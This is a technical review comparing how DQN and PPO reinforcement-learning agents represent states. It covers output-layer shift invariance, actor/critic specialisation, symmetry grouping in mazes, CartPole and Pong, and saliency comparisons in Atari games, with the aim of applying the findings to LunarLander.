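Whether an explanation counts as universal also depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks with different neurons all follow one abstract algorithm, a version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders after several divisions. The two papers share most of their authors, so neither independently confirms the other. More abstract descriptions are also easier for different networks to share. For example, nearly every agent that can land slows down before touching the ground, but that description doesn't explain what any of its neurons do.

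The current evidence is close to what Chughtai and colleagues concluded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models as support for weak universality. It finds less support for strong universality, partly because most of the evidence comes from similarity measures whose results recent studies have found fragile.

The meanings of these terms have changed, though. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its definitions from a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. In that review, weak universality means that features depend on the task, data and architecture, and that models sharing all three end up with similar features. Chughtai and colleagues found different features in networks that shared all three. Their result supports weak universality under their own definition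 but counts against it under the definition in the 2026 paper.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, replaces the two labels with five respects in which mechanisms can be the same: what they do, where in the network they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other parts, and what geometric form they take. He examined nine seeds of a language model at each of four sizes, looking for components that attend to the word or word fragment just before the current one. These appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their position in the network varied much more. He adds that attending to the previous word doesn't by itself establish what such a component does for the model. Similarly, pairing two neurons doesn't establish that they have the same effect.

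## What each training objective leads a network to keep

A DQN has to predict how many points the agent will collect, while a PPO actor only has to pick good actions. Even before comparing trained agents, we can use this difference to get some idea of how similar their neurons should be.

### Adding a constant to every output

Suppose a PPO actor outputs the logits 0, 1, 2 and 0 for the four actions in LunarLander. Adding 10 to each gives 10, 11, 12 and 10. In the softmax function, this multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same number, which cancels:

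e^(zᵢ + c) / Σ e^(zⱼ + c) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The agent still fires its main engine with probability 0.61. PPO's policy objective depends on the outputs only through these probabilities, so the shift doesn't affect training either. The constant c can also vary from state to state. An actor could add 50 to all its logits in safe states and subtract 50 in dangerous ones, and still fly the same way.

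Now take a DQN network with correct Q-values of 42, 40, 50 and 45, and add 10 to each. The agent still picks the third action, but all four estimates are 10 points too high. On the last step of an episode, training corrects the full error of 10. At other steps, the estimate for the next state, which is part of the target, may be shifted too. With a shift of c(s) now and c(s′) in the next state, the error is

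c(s) − γc(s′)

With γ = 0.99, shifting the value estimates of both the current and next states by 10 gives an error of only 0.1, while shifting only the current state's estimate by 10 gives an error of 10. Training therefore most strongly corrects errors in how value changes from one state to the next. The output layer's biases can supply a constant shared by all states, but the hidden layers must supply the part that varies between states. A Q-network must therefore encode how good a state is, while an actor doesn't have to.

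Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this split into a Q-network. One stream of layers estimates the value V(s), another estimates the advantage A(s, a) of each action, and the network adds them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

The Q-values alone don't determine the state value V and the advantages A, since adding a constant to V and subtracting it from every A leaves their sum unchanged. Wang and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by subtracting the average advantage across actions from each advantage. The agent can then choose its actions from the advantage stream alone.

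"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" also measured which parts of the screen affected each stream in the driving game Enduro. The value stream was sensitive to the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream hardly responded to the picture unless a car was directly in front and steering mattered. This is the expected pattern, although the paper illustrates it with only two moments of play.

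### Splitting the Blackjack weights

Single neurons can be split the same way. Jiang and colleagues published the output weights of five neurons in their Blackjack agent. Each neuron has one weight for the Q-value of sticking and one for the Q-value of hitting. The mean of the two weights is the neuron's value part, which shifts both Q-values equally, and the difference (stick minus hit) is its action part, which changes the gap between them.

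| Neuron | Label | Stick | Hit | Value part | Action part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Sum is 17 to 21 | 0.371 | 0.157 | 0.264 | 0.214 |
| 13 | Sum is 6 to 10 | −0.811 | −0.352 | −0.582 | −0.459 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | −0.195 | −0.083 | −0.139 | −0.112 |
| 6 | Sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.078 | −0.189 | −0.056 | 0.267 |
| 60 | Sum is 20 or 21, no usable ace, dealer shows 10 | −0.148 | −0.268 | −0.208 | 0.120 |

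Adding half the action part to the value part gives the original weight for sticking, and subtracting it gives the original weight for hitting. For neuron 28, the weights are 0.264 + 0.107 = 0.371 for sticking and 0.264 − 0.107 = 0.157 for hitting.

Neuron 17 is easy to interpret. A strong dealer's card lowers the agent's expected return whether it hits or sticks, and makes sticking on a middling hand riskier. With a hand of 15 against a 9, the neuron's activation is 1.069. It lowers the estimate for sticking by 0.208 and the estimate for hitting by 0.089. This reduces their average by about 0.15 and shifts the difference between them by 0.12 in favour of hitting.

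Neuron 60 is harder to interpret because its label describes strong hands but the neuron lowers both estimates, and its Jaccard score is only 0.60. The hands in its label are also in the label of neuron 28, which raises both estimates, so neuron 60 may partly correct for neuron 28. The value part of one neuron therefore doesn't show whether a hand is good or bad.

The value part contributes 86% of the sum of the squared weights for neurons 28 and 17, 87% for neuron 13 and 92% for neuron 60, but only 15% for neuron 6. Four of these neurons therefore contribute mostly to estimating how good the situation is. Jiang and colleagues chose the five neurons as representative examples, so the others may have a different balance.

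### What this predicts for a PPO actor

In an actor with discrete actions, the value part of a neuron's output weights has no effect on the action probabilities, because it shifts all the logits equally. Training also hardly changes it. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, show that whenever a softmax follows the last layer, the gradients for a neuron's output weights sum to zero. Suppose all four actions have probability 0.25 and firing the main engine turned out well. The update raises the main engine's logit in proportion to 0.75 and lowers each of the other three in proportion to 0.25, so the changes cancel.

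In an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, the sum of a neuron's output weights therefore never changes. Kunin and colleagues warn that the step sizes used in practice can break such conservation laws. Ordinary gradient steps of any size don't change this particular sum, however, because the changes to the weights cancel at each step. Weight decay (a penalty that shrinks all weights) does change it, and so can optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately. Either way, the value part of an actor's output weights reflects the starting weights and the optimiser, not something the agent has learned about value.

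If a neuron in the last hidden layer has four equal output weights, it shifts all four logits by the same amount, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The policy objective therefore gives the neuron no training signal and can't make it a better detector of anything. In a DQN, the same neuron could be one of the most useful, because it raises or lowers all the action-value estimates at once.

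In a PPO actor with its own hidden layers, neurons that matter mainly for the choice of action, such as neuron 6, should therefore have counterparts more often than neurons that mainly track value. A detector for sums of 17 to 21 could still appear, because an actor also has to choose when to stick. But the actor could respond the same way to all five sums, whereas a Q-network has to give 21 a higher estimate than 17, since 21 wins more often. The label "17, 18, 19, 20 or 21" could fit the detector in either network, because it describes only whether a neuron is on.

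Jiang and colleagues published no output weights for their PPO agent, so their results can't test this prediction. An actor may also keep value information that it doesn't need. Many facts, such as the lander's height and speed, matter for both value and the choice of action, and even random weights pass a lot of information from one layer to the next.

The prediction is less clear when the actor and critic share hidden layers, because the critic's errors also train the neurons the actor uses. However, *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* reports that the policy's training signal dominated the shared layers of a PPO network in one maze task.

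### Same action, different value

Two game states can have the same best action but different values. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the opening scenes of two levels of the video game Ninja. The scenes have different backgrounds but are otherwise equivalent, and the best action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and it gets 10 points at the end of each. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the opening scenes would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1 points.

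To predict these values, a network has to identify the level, and the background colour is an easy clue. If the actor shares layers with the critic, it may come to depend on the colour too and then play badly in new levels. Raileanu and Fergus therefore use separate networks for the actor and critic. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopts their design for the same reason.

Separating the policy and value networks can also make learning worse. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier experiments in which agents with fully separate networks learned far less well than agents with a shared one, and made no visible progress on many games. They attribute this to the policy objective's training signal, which is sparse and noisy, while value errors provide a denser one. Their own policy network therefore also learns to predict advantages. Learning to predict value can help an actor find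 useful features, even though it may not need value information to act.

### An assembly line with two incompatible summaries

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the best representation for an actor is generally not the best one for a critic. They call a representation best if it allows the lowest possible training loss with the fewest distinct internal states.

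In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part it has to judge next. A correct decision gets a higher reward than a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or has judged the last part.

The best actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and can ignore how many parts are left. The best critic needs a different internal state for each possible value, which depends on how many parts are left. If each correct decision earns 1 point without discounting, a perfect inspector with three parts left has an expected return of 3 points whether the next part is good or defective, so the critic can ignore that part's quality. An actor with only the critic's internal state couldn't distinguish good parts from defective ones, and its best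 policy would be to reject everything so that the episode doesn't end early.

The example also shows what DQN would require, although Garcin and colleagues don't discuss this. Suppose mistakes earn nothing. With three parts left and a good one next, accepting is worth 3 points and rejecting 2. If the next part is defective, accepting is worth 0 and rejecting 3. The Q-network therefore has to distinguish both the part's quality and the number remaining. For a line of three parts, the actor needs two internal states, the critic three and the Q-network six.

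Real networks have room for more than the minimum, so they don't have to discard anything. Whether they do is a question for experiments.

### What actors and critics kept in practice

Garcin and colleagues trained each agent on 200 levels of a game from Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels and 15 discrete actions. They compared two kinds of PPO agent, one whose actor and critic share hidden layers and one whose actor and critic have separate layers, and measured how much information the layers contained about four things.

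They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. I is 0 if X and Y are unrelated, and 1 bit if X reveals the result of a fair coin toss Y. In the table below, Z is the hidden activations at one step and Z′ is those at the next. The percentages compare the separate networks with the shared one.

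| Measure | What the activations reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z; L) | Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z; V) | The return from this step to the end of the episode | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z, Z′); A) | Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z; Z′) | Whether two sets of activations come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

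Most of this fits the assembly line example. The critic keeps more information about the level than the actor does, because values depend on what is still to come in it. It also keeps much more about which states follow each other, because the value of one state is closely tied to the value of the next. That information is less useful for an actor, since the best action can change completely from one step to the next. Two other algorithms, PPG and DCPG, specialised in the same direction.

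The 37% rise in the actor's value information is harder to explain, because after separation the actor no longer receives any training signal from value errors. Garcin and colleagues considered that the actor might have become better at extracting value information, or that the agent might have encountered scenes that contained more of it. The critic can influence which scenes the agent encounters because its estimates help determine the advantages that train the policy.

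To distinguish between these explanations, they divided the information in the activations by the information in the game images. The shared network kept 89.3% of the available value information and the separate actor kept 90.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. The images contained more value information after separation. This supports the second explanation, at least for PPO.

Although the constant-shift argument implies that an actor need not keep value information, the separate actor kept 90% of what was available, almost as much as the critic's 94%. Someone comparing DQN with PPO could therefore find plenty of value information in an actor that doesn't need it. The gap was much wider for the identity of the level, where the actor kept 52% of the available information and the critic kept 88%.

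Some algorithms deliberately train the actor to represent value information. PPG periodically trains the actor's layers to predict value, and Garcin and colleagues found that this improved performance when the training batches were large and varied. They also tried the MICo objective, which arranges activations so that the distances between them reflect differences in value. Applying it to a PPO actor raised the share of level information from 52% to 85% and generally made agents perform worse. Value information seems to help an actor when it holds across levels and to hurt when it identifies particular levels.

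All these figures depend on an estimator that uses each data point's three nearest neighbours in a sample of 4,096 steps per agent. Garcin and colleagues report that other settings gave broadly similar results. But the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in the images, which have thousands of dimensions, so some of the calculated shares came out above 100% and were capped. Nearest neighbours also depend on how a layer arranges its activations. A layer that scrambles its input without losing anything contains just as much information as before, but an estimator with limited data may not detect it. A fall of 96% may therefore mean that the information became harder to find rather than that it was lost.

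For continuous actions, Garcin and colleagues used four simulated control tasks in which the agent sees images with a video playing over them. They state that the specialisation occurs there too, but show the measurements only in charts. Their list of settings includes no PPO agent with shared layers for these tasks, so they seem to have compared the actor with the critic, without a shared network as a baseline.

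None of the experiments included DQN. LunarLander is also much simpler, since the agent receives eight numbers instead of images and doesn't have a set of training levels to memorise. The general pattern of specialisation may carry over to LunarLander, but the percentages probably don't.

### Four logits or two throttle values

The action space changes what the last layer needs from the neurons before it. Each output is a weighted sum of those neurons plus a bias, so the number of outputs limits how many independent combinations of neurons can affect the outputs.

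| Network | Outputs | Combinations that can matter | Effect of adding 0.5 to every output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4 Q-values | 4 | Same action, wrong estimates |
| PPO actor, discrete | 4 logits | 3 | None |
| PPO actor, continuous | 2 means | 2 | Different throttle settings |
| PPO critic | 1 value | 1 | Wrong estimate |

The discrete actor has three combinations instead of four because only the differences between logits affect the action probabilities. The continuous actor has two if its standard deviations don't depend on the state, as in the official PPO code. Unlike the logits, its means can't all be shifted by a constant without changing the policy. For example, raising the main engine's mean from 0.2 to 0.7 raises the typical engine power from 60% to 85%. The split into a value part and an action part therefore doesn't work for a continuous actor's output weights. The actor still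 doesn't have to encode value, though, since neither throttle setting is an estimate of the return.

A continuous actor also needs more precise outputs than a discrete one. In a discrete actor, logits of 0, 0, 5 and 0 give the main engine a probability of 0.98, and raising the 5 to 10 brings that probability close to 1. Once one action is clearly ahead, the exact gap hardly matters, so a neuron that is simply on or off can be enough. A continuous actor's throttle mean has to be accurate, which may favour neurons that respond by degrees. Labels based on a threshold of zero would describe those neurons less well, so their Jaccard scores might be lower.

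In LunarLander, this difference could be small. The best plan runs the engine at full power or not at all, so a continuous actor may learn to use almost only those two settings. Some continuous policies also pass their samples through tanh to keep them within bounds, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, and this shrinks differences between large values.

There is little direct evidence on how the output layer affects a PPO actor's neurons. The closest evidence comes from supervised learning, where networks learn from correct answers. After long training, a network that sorts inputs into classes often reaches neural collapse, where all inputs of one class have nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) contrasts this with networks that predict continuous numbers, whose activations tend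 to settle into a flat region with as many dimensions as there are numbers to predict.

Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found this second pattern in networks that learned to imitate expert controllers of three simulated robots. The last hidden layer had 256 neurons, but nearly all the variation in their activations lay in two dimensions for the robots with two action values and in three for the robot with three. If the same happened in a continuous LunarLander actor, the activation of every neuron in that layer would be a weighted sum of the same two numbers. The neurons' labels would then mostly describe when the agent uses each throttle setting. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, also found the pattern in earlier layers.

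It is doubtful whether PPO produces the same effect. Andriopoulos and colleagues saw no collapse without weight decay, and the PPO settings that Garcin and colleagues list don't include weight decay. PPO also learns from its own changing behaviour, while the imitating networks had a fixed set of correct answers. Clusters can form even when actions are continuous. *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (2024) reports that the visual features of robot controllers trained by imitation cluster according to what the robot has to do.

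A more direct test would keep PPO and the continuous task and change only the output layer. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) describes a suitable design, which divides the range of each action dimension into a fixed number of settings and gives each setting its own logit. With five settings per throttle, a LunarLander actor would have ten logits in two softmax groups. Adding the same constant to every logit in a group leaves its probabilities unchanged, so eight combinations of neurons could affect the policy instead of two. If this agent's neuron labels differed from those of an ordinary continuous PPO agent by more than labels usually differ between random seeds, the output layer would be the likely cause.

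## What comparisons of trained agents have found

A Q-network has to estimate returns and an actor doesn't, so they may differ in which states they represent similarly. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026), probably the most direct published comparison of DQN and PPO, found that DQN's hidden layers grouped states that are equivalent in the structure of the task, while PPO's grouped states that call for the same action. The study compared whole layers, not single neurons, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether explanations of single neurons carry over.

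### Two ways for states to be alike

This example uses a two-by-two grid with the goal in the top right corner. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it gets 1 point for reaching the goal. The example compares the other three squares using a discount factor of 0.99.

| Square | Value | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.99 | Up or right |
| Bottom right | 1 | Up |
| Top left | 1 | Right |

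The bottom right and top left squares need different actions, but the agent is one step from the goal in both. Flipping the grid along the diagonal through the goal swaps these squares, and it also swaps up with right and down with left. One network might group the two squares because they are mirror images. Another might group the top left square with the bottom left one if it has learned to go right from both.

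Halvagal and colleagues define the first kind of grouping with a concept from the theory of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a formal description of a task, which consists of its states, its actions, and the rules for rewards and for which state comes next. An MDP homomorphism maps one such task onto another, usually smaller one, and preserves the rewards and outcomes. It has a map σ for the states and a map α for the actions, and the action map can differ from state to state. As van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, define it, two conditions must hold:

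R̄(σ(s), αₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

T̄(σ(s′) | σ(s), αₛ(a)) = Σ T(s″ | s, a)

R is the reward, T is the probability of the next state, and a bar marks the smaller task. The sum runs over all states s″ that σ merges with s′.

In the grid, σ merges the bottom right and top left squares, which leaves three states. The first condition holds because going up from one and right from the other both earn 1 point. For the second condition, going up from the bottom left square leads to the top left with probability 1 and to the bottom right with probability 0. Going right does the reverse, so either action takes the agent to the merged state with probability 1.

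States that merge always have the same optimal value but can have different best actions, so they are useful for finding out whether a layer reflects the value of states or the choice of action.

### DQN and PPO in a labyrinth

The main experiment used a maze of forking corridors, six levels deep, modelled on one neuroscientists built for mice. The agent could move in four directions. It got 1 point at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps.

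Both agents had two hidden convolutional layers, which scan the input for local patterns, followed by two hidden fully connected layers of 128 neurons. In the PPO agent, the actor and critic shared these layers and split only at the end. Both agents used the same learning rate and optimiser, but PPO trained for 4 million steps and DQN for 10,000 episodes, which is at most 2 million steps. Both learned to solve the maze optimally.

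Halvagal and colleagues then recorded every layer's activations in every state of the maze. They subtracted each neuron's average and computed the cosine similarity of each pair of states:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x and y are the lists of activations in the two states. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Subtracting each neuron's average activation can change the similarity considerably. For example, if a layer of two neurons has activations (3, 1) in one state and (1, 3) in another, the similarity before subtraction is 0.6. If both neurons average 2, the centred lists are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the similarity is −1.

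In DQN's two fully connected layers, symmetric states were more similar than the average pair of states, but states with the same best action were not. The reverse was true in PPO's layers, and PPO's grouping of states by best action continued into the output parts of both the actor and the critic. This is a little surprising for the critic, which doesn't choose actions, and it contrasts with the specialised critics that Garcin and colleagues found in agents with separate networks. Both patterns appeared before performance peaked during training.

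The two kinds of grouping overlap, which could have confused the comparison. Of all pairs of states in the maze, 2.4% are symmetric and 30% share a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric.

If a layer responded only to the best action, with a similarity of 0.5 for pairs with the same best action and 0 for all others, its symmetric pairs would average 0.31. That is about twice the average of 0.15 for all pairs, even though the layer contains no information about symmetry. If a layer responded only to symmetry, with a similarity of 0.5 for symmetric pairs and 0 for all others, pairs with the same best action would average 0.025 and all pairs 0.012, a difference too small to notice.

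DQN's result can't be a side effect of grouping by action, because its same-action pairs were no more alike than average. PPO's symmetric pairs should have been more alike than average simply because most of them share an action, but they stayed near the baseline. Something else in PPO's layers must make them less alike, perhaps because the two members of a pair can be far apart in the maze.

DQN might also group symmetric states without representing symmetry itself. Symmetric states have equal values because they are equally far from the goal, so a layer that sorted states by value alone would group them together. This hardly matters for a comparison with PPO, because whether or not DQN represents symmetry, its layers reflect how good a state is, while PPO's reflect what to do in it.

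### Is it the objective or the data?

DQN and PPO differ both in what they learn to predict and in the data they learn from. DQN learns from stored past experiences, while PPO learns only from experiences collected with the latest version of its policy. Either difference could have produced the two patterns.

To separate them, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with a method called Deep SARSA(n). Like DQN it estimates action values, and like PPO it learns on-policy. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, because the target uses the next action that the agent really takes instead of the best one:

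y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

In the earlier LunarLander example, DQN's target was 50.5 because the highest of the four estimates for the next state was 50. If the agent explores and takes the fourth action, whose estimate is 45, SARSA's target is 1.0 + 0.99 × 45 = 45.55.

SARSA, DQN and PPO all learned a smaller maze, four levels deep. SARSA and DQN grouped symmetric states, and PPO again did not. SARSA and DQN also grouped states moderately by action, though less than PPO did. SARSA collects its data the way PPO does but still resembled DQN, so the objective probably explains the difference between DQN and PPO.

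A shaping reward used to train SARSA weakens this control. SARSA learns slowly when the only reward is at the goal, so Halvagal and colleagues added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ depends on the distance to the goal. This addition doesn't change which policy is best, but it gives the agent direct information about distance, and symmetric states are equally far from the goal. The paper mentions shaping only for SARSA. If DQN and PPO trained without it, SARSA may have learned to treat symmetric states alike because of the shaping. Giving PPO the same shaping reward would show whether shaping has this effect.

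### Weaker differences in CartPole and Pong

A maze with an exact symmetry is a favourable case, so Halvagal and colleagues also tried two standard tasks. One was CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. Van der Pol and colleagues use CartPole as their main example of a symmetric task. Mirroring a state, so that a pole falling to the right falls to the left instead, leaves the state's value unchanged and reverses the best action.

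The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and PPO's actor and critic were separate networks. Halvagal and colleagues sampled 500 random states and compared each with its reflection. No list of the best actions in CartPole exists, so they counted two states as sharing an action if the trained agent chose the same one in both.

Both agents grouped states by action this time, and states with opposite actions had negative similarity. Reflected states had higher similarity than random pairs only in DQN.

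The grouping by action may need little learning. Suppose an agent pushes right whenever some weighted sum of the four inputs is positive, and the states are spread evenly in all directions. Then the raw inputs already have an average cosine similarity of about 0.18 for pairs with the same action and −0.18 for pairs with opposite actions. The similarity of reflected states is harder to get by accident. Reflection reverses the sign of all four inputs, which makes the cosine similarity of the raw inputs −1, so DQN's layers must have changed that relationship considerably. (The description of the method mentions "negating position and velocity". If this left out the pole's angle and rotation speed, the pairs were not true reflections.)

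For Pong, a video game that is symmetric from top to bottom, Halvagal and colleagues used DQN and PPO agents from a public library. The representations of a state and its reflection were slightly more similar than those of random pairs in DQN, and no more similar in PPO. PPO grouped states by action only in its last layers, most clearly in the part used only by the actor.

| Task | DQN: symmetric states | DQN: same action | PPO: symmetric states | PPO: same action |
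|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, six levels | More similar | Near baseline | Near baseline | More similar |
| Maze, four levels | More similar | Moderately more similar | Near baseline | More similar |
| CartPole | More similar | More similar | Near baseline | More similar |
| Pong | Slightly more similar | Near baseline | Near baseline | More similar in late layers |

The columns for symmetric states are consistent across all four tasks, while DQN's grouping by action appears in only some of them. This fits the agents' different objectives quite well, since both must choose actions but only DQN must estimate values.

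The reliability of this consistency depends on how many agents it is based on. The appendix on training settings doesn't give the number of random seeds for the mazes, CartPole or Pong. If each cell of the table is based on one or two agents, some of the smaller differences, especially in Pong, could be ordinary variation between seeds.

Halvagal and colleagues call their findings an initial characterisation and list several limits. They used only cosine similarity, and other measures of geometry might show a different structure. They have no theory that predicts which symmetries an algorithm will pick up. They also left out other kinds of algorithm, such as soft actor-critic, which combines a learned Q-function with a separate actor.

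They looked for practical consequences by training agents on one Atari game and then on another with a new output layer. They tested all six ordered pairs of Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong, with three seeds each. Training on the first game improved DQN's final score on the second in five of the six pairs, and PPO's in only one.

They link DQN's advantage to symmetry, but the transfer results add little support for this. In five of the six transfers, DQN gained between 0.01 and 1.30 points, and most of these gains are smaller than the spread between runs. In the sixth, from Space Invaders to Pong, it lost 5.89 points, which they explain by the change from a left–right to a top–bottom symmetry. But DQN gained 0.91 from Breakout to Pong, where the symmetry changes in the same way, and only 0.01 from Breakout to Space Invaders, where it stays the same.

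### Which parts of the screen the agents use

Agents can also be compared using saliency maps, which estimate how much each input pixel contributes to a network's output. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) used these maps to compare four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman.

The four algorithms were DQN, PPO, QR-DQN and A2C (advantage actor-critic). QR-DQN is a version of DQN that estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. A2C is a policy-gradient method like PPO but without the clipping. Each algorithm had ten agents per game, all with the same hidden layers.

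The method starts at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, dividing the output among the neurons that contributed to it. In the last hidden layer, it keeps the neurons that together account for 90% of the total. It then traces each one back to the pixels and adds up the contributions from each object, such as the ball or the paddle. Each agent's profile gives the share of relevance that belongs to each object, averaged over 50 fixed game situations.

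Because there were ten agents per algorithm, Beylier and colleagues could check whether algorithms differed by more than random seeds do. Forty agents make 780 pairs, of which 180 are within one algorithm and 600 are across two. They ranked all pairs by the distance between their profiles and computed

R = (mean rank across algorithms − mean rank within algorithms) / 390

If every pair within an algorithm is closer than every pair across algorithms, the mean ranks are 90.5 and 480.5, and R is 1. If the algorithm makes no difference, R is about 0. R was 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pacman. For each game, shuffling the algorithm names 99 times gave a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles.

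Differences this large are unlikely to come from random seeds, but they may come partly from settings. For example, PPO used a discount factor of 0.98, while the other algorithms used 0.99. Beylier and colleagues treat an algorithm's usual settings as part of the algorithm.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. Early in training, all four algorithms shifted relevance from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle. Later, the bricks' share of relevance rose to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO. Skill doesn't explain the difference, because QR-DQN scored about 400 points, as did A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200.

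Saliency maps can be misleading, so Beylier and colleagues also tested the agents after changing the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their points, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display affected none of the agents. This is good evidence that the value-based agents, DQN and QR-DQN, depended on the bricks.

The objective may also explain part of this, since the remaining bricks determine how many points are still available, which matters for value, while the next paddle movement depends mostly on the ball. But Beylier and colleagues found that the size of DQN's replay memory also affected the result. They trained three DQN agents for each memory size. With 100,000 or a million stored steps, the bricks' share was about 60%. With much smaller memories it fell to as little as 25%, close to the policy-gradient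 agents, and DQN became less sensitive to the bricks' colour.

A DQN agent with a small memory still has to estimate returns, so the objective alone can't account for the 60%. A small memory holds mostly recent experiences, which makes the data more like PPO's. The data therefore seem to matter a lot in Breakout, whereas the SARSA experiment suggests that they hardly matter in the maze. Both findings can be correct, since one concerns which objects a network relies on and the other concerns which states it groups together. A small memory also had less effect on QR-DQN, so something besides data must be involved.

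Two other comparisons provide much weaker evidence. In one, *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to hide as much of the screen as possible without changing the agent's actions or value estimates, so that only what the agent needs stays visible. They found "no remarkable difference" between a PPO agent and an A2C agent, although PPO's visible regions were somewhat clearer and more complete. The finding rests on visual inspection of one set of pictures, and it has no bearing on DQN because PPO and A2C are both policy-gradient methods. It agrees with the Breakout result, where A2C and PPO gave the bricks a similar share.

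*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared DQN and PPO with three agents that get extra reward for exploring, all on the platform game CoinRun. Among other things, it measured how neatly the agents' states fall into clusters, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher means better separated. DQN scored 0.28, PPO 0.34 and the best exploring agent 0.46.

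Pandev computed these scores with a separate network that learned to compress the game images each agent had encountered, so they don't describe the agents' own hidden layers. An agent that visits more varied places can get a different score regardless of what its own neurons do. DQN also learned the game badly, and its rewards stayed low and flat throughout, so the comparison is between a poor player and better ones. It covers a single game, and Pandev doesn't report the number of seeds.

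### Different geometry, identical neurons

DQN and PPO could have matching neurons even if they group states differently, because the similarity between two states is a sum over all the neurons in the layer.

Suppose two CartPole agents each have a layer of 64 neurons, and the layer contains only two kinds. A value neuron has an activation of 1 in safe states and −1 in dangerous ones, so it responds to a state and its reflection in the same way. A direction neuron has an activation of 1 when the agent should push right and −1 when it should push left, so reflection reverses its sign. The DQN agent has 48 value neurons and 16 direction neurons, and the PPO agent has 16 and 48. The cosine similarity between a state and its reflection is then

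DQN: (48 − 16) / 64 = 0.5

PPO: (16 − 48) / 64 = −0.5

The geometry is very different, but 16 value neurons and 16 direction neurons in one agent, half of each layer, have exact counterparts in the other.

Even a complete match is possible. If both agents have 32 neurons of each kind, but the activations of the value neurons are doubled in DQN and those of the direction neurons are doubled in PPO, the similarities become 0.6 and −0.6. Every neuron then has a partner in the other agent that differs only in scale, so all the labels are the same too.

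The results of Halvagal and colleagues are therefore compatible with many matching neurons or with none. They make it less likely that the layers match as a whole, because the simplest reason for PPO's lack of mirror similarity is that few of its neurons respond mainly to value. Testing whether this is the actual reason would require examining single neurons rather than averages over a layer.

All the agents in these comparisons of DQN and PPO had discrete actions, so the comparisons also don't show whether a continuous action space would make a difference. Beylier and colleagues trained PPO agents with continuous actions to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles, but they didn't train any value-based or discrete-action agents on the same tasks.

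### From CartPole to LunarLander

CartPole is the most similar to LunarLander of the tasks with a published comparison. In both, the agent receives physical quantities (four in CartPole, eight in LunarLander) instead of an image, and a small fully connected network can learn the task. The Breakout results depend on brick colours and other screen features, which LunarLander doesn't have.

LunarLander also has a left–right symmetry. Reflecting a state reverses the signs of the horizontal position, horizontal velocity, tilt and rotation speed, swaps the two leg contacts, and leaves height and vertical velocity unchanged. The left and right engines swap, but the main engine stays the same. A craft that is falling too fast should fire its main engine whether it is left or right of the pad, so many states in LunarLander have the same best action as their reflections, whereas in CartPole the best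 action always reverses. Only states where the best action is to fire a side engine would cleanly separate the two kinds of grouping.

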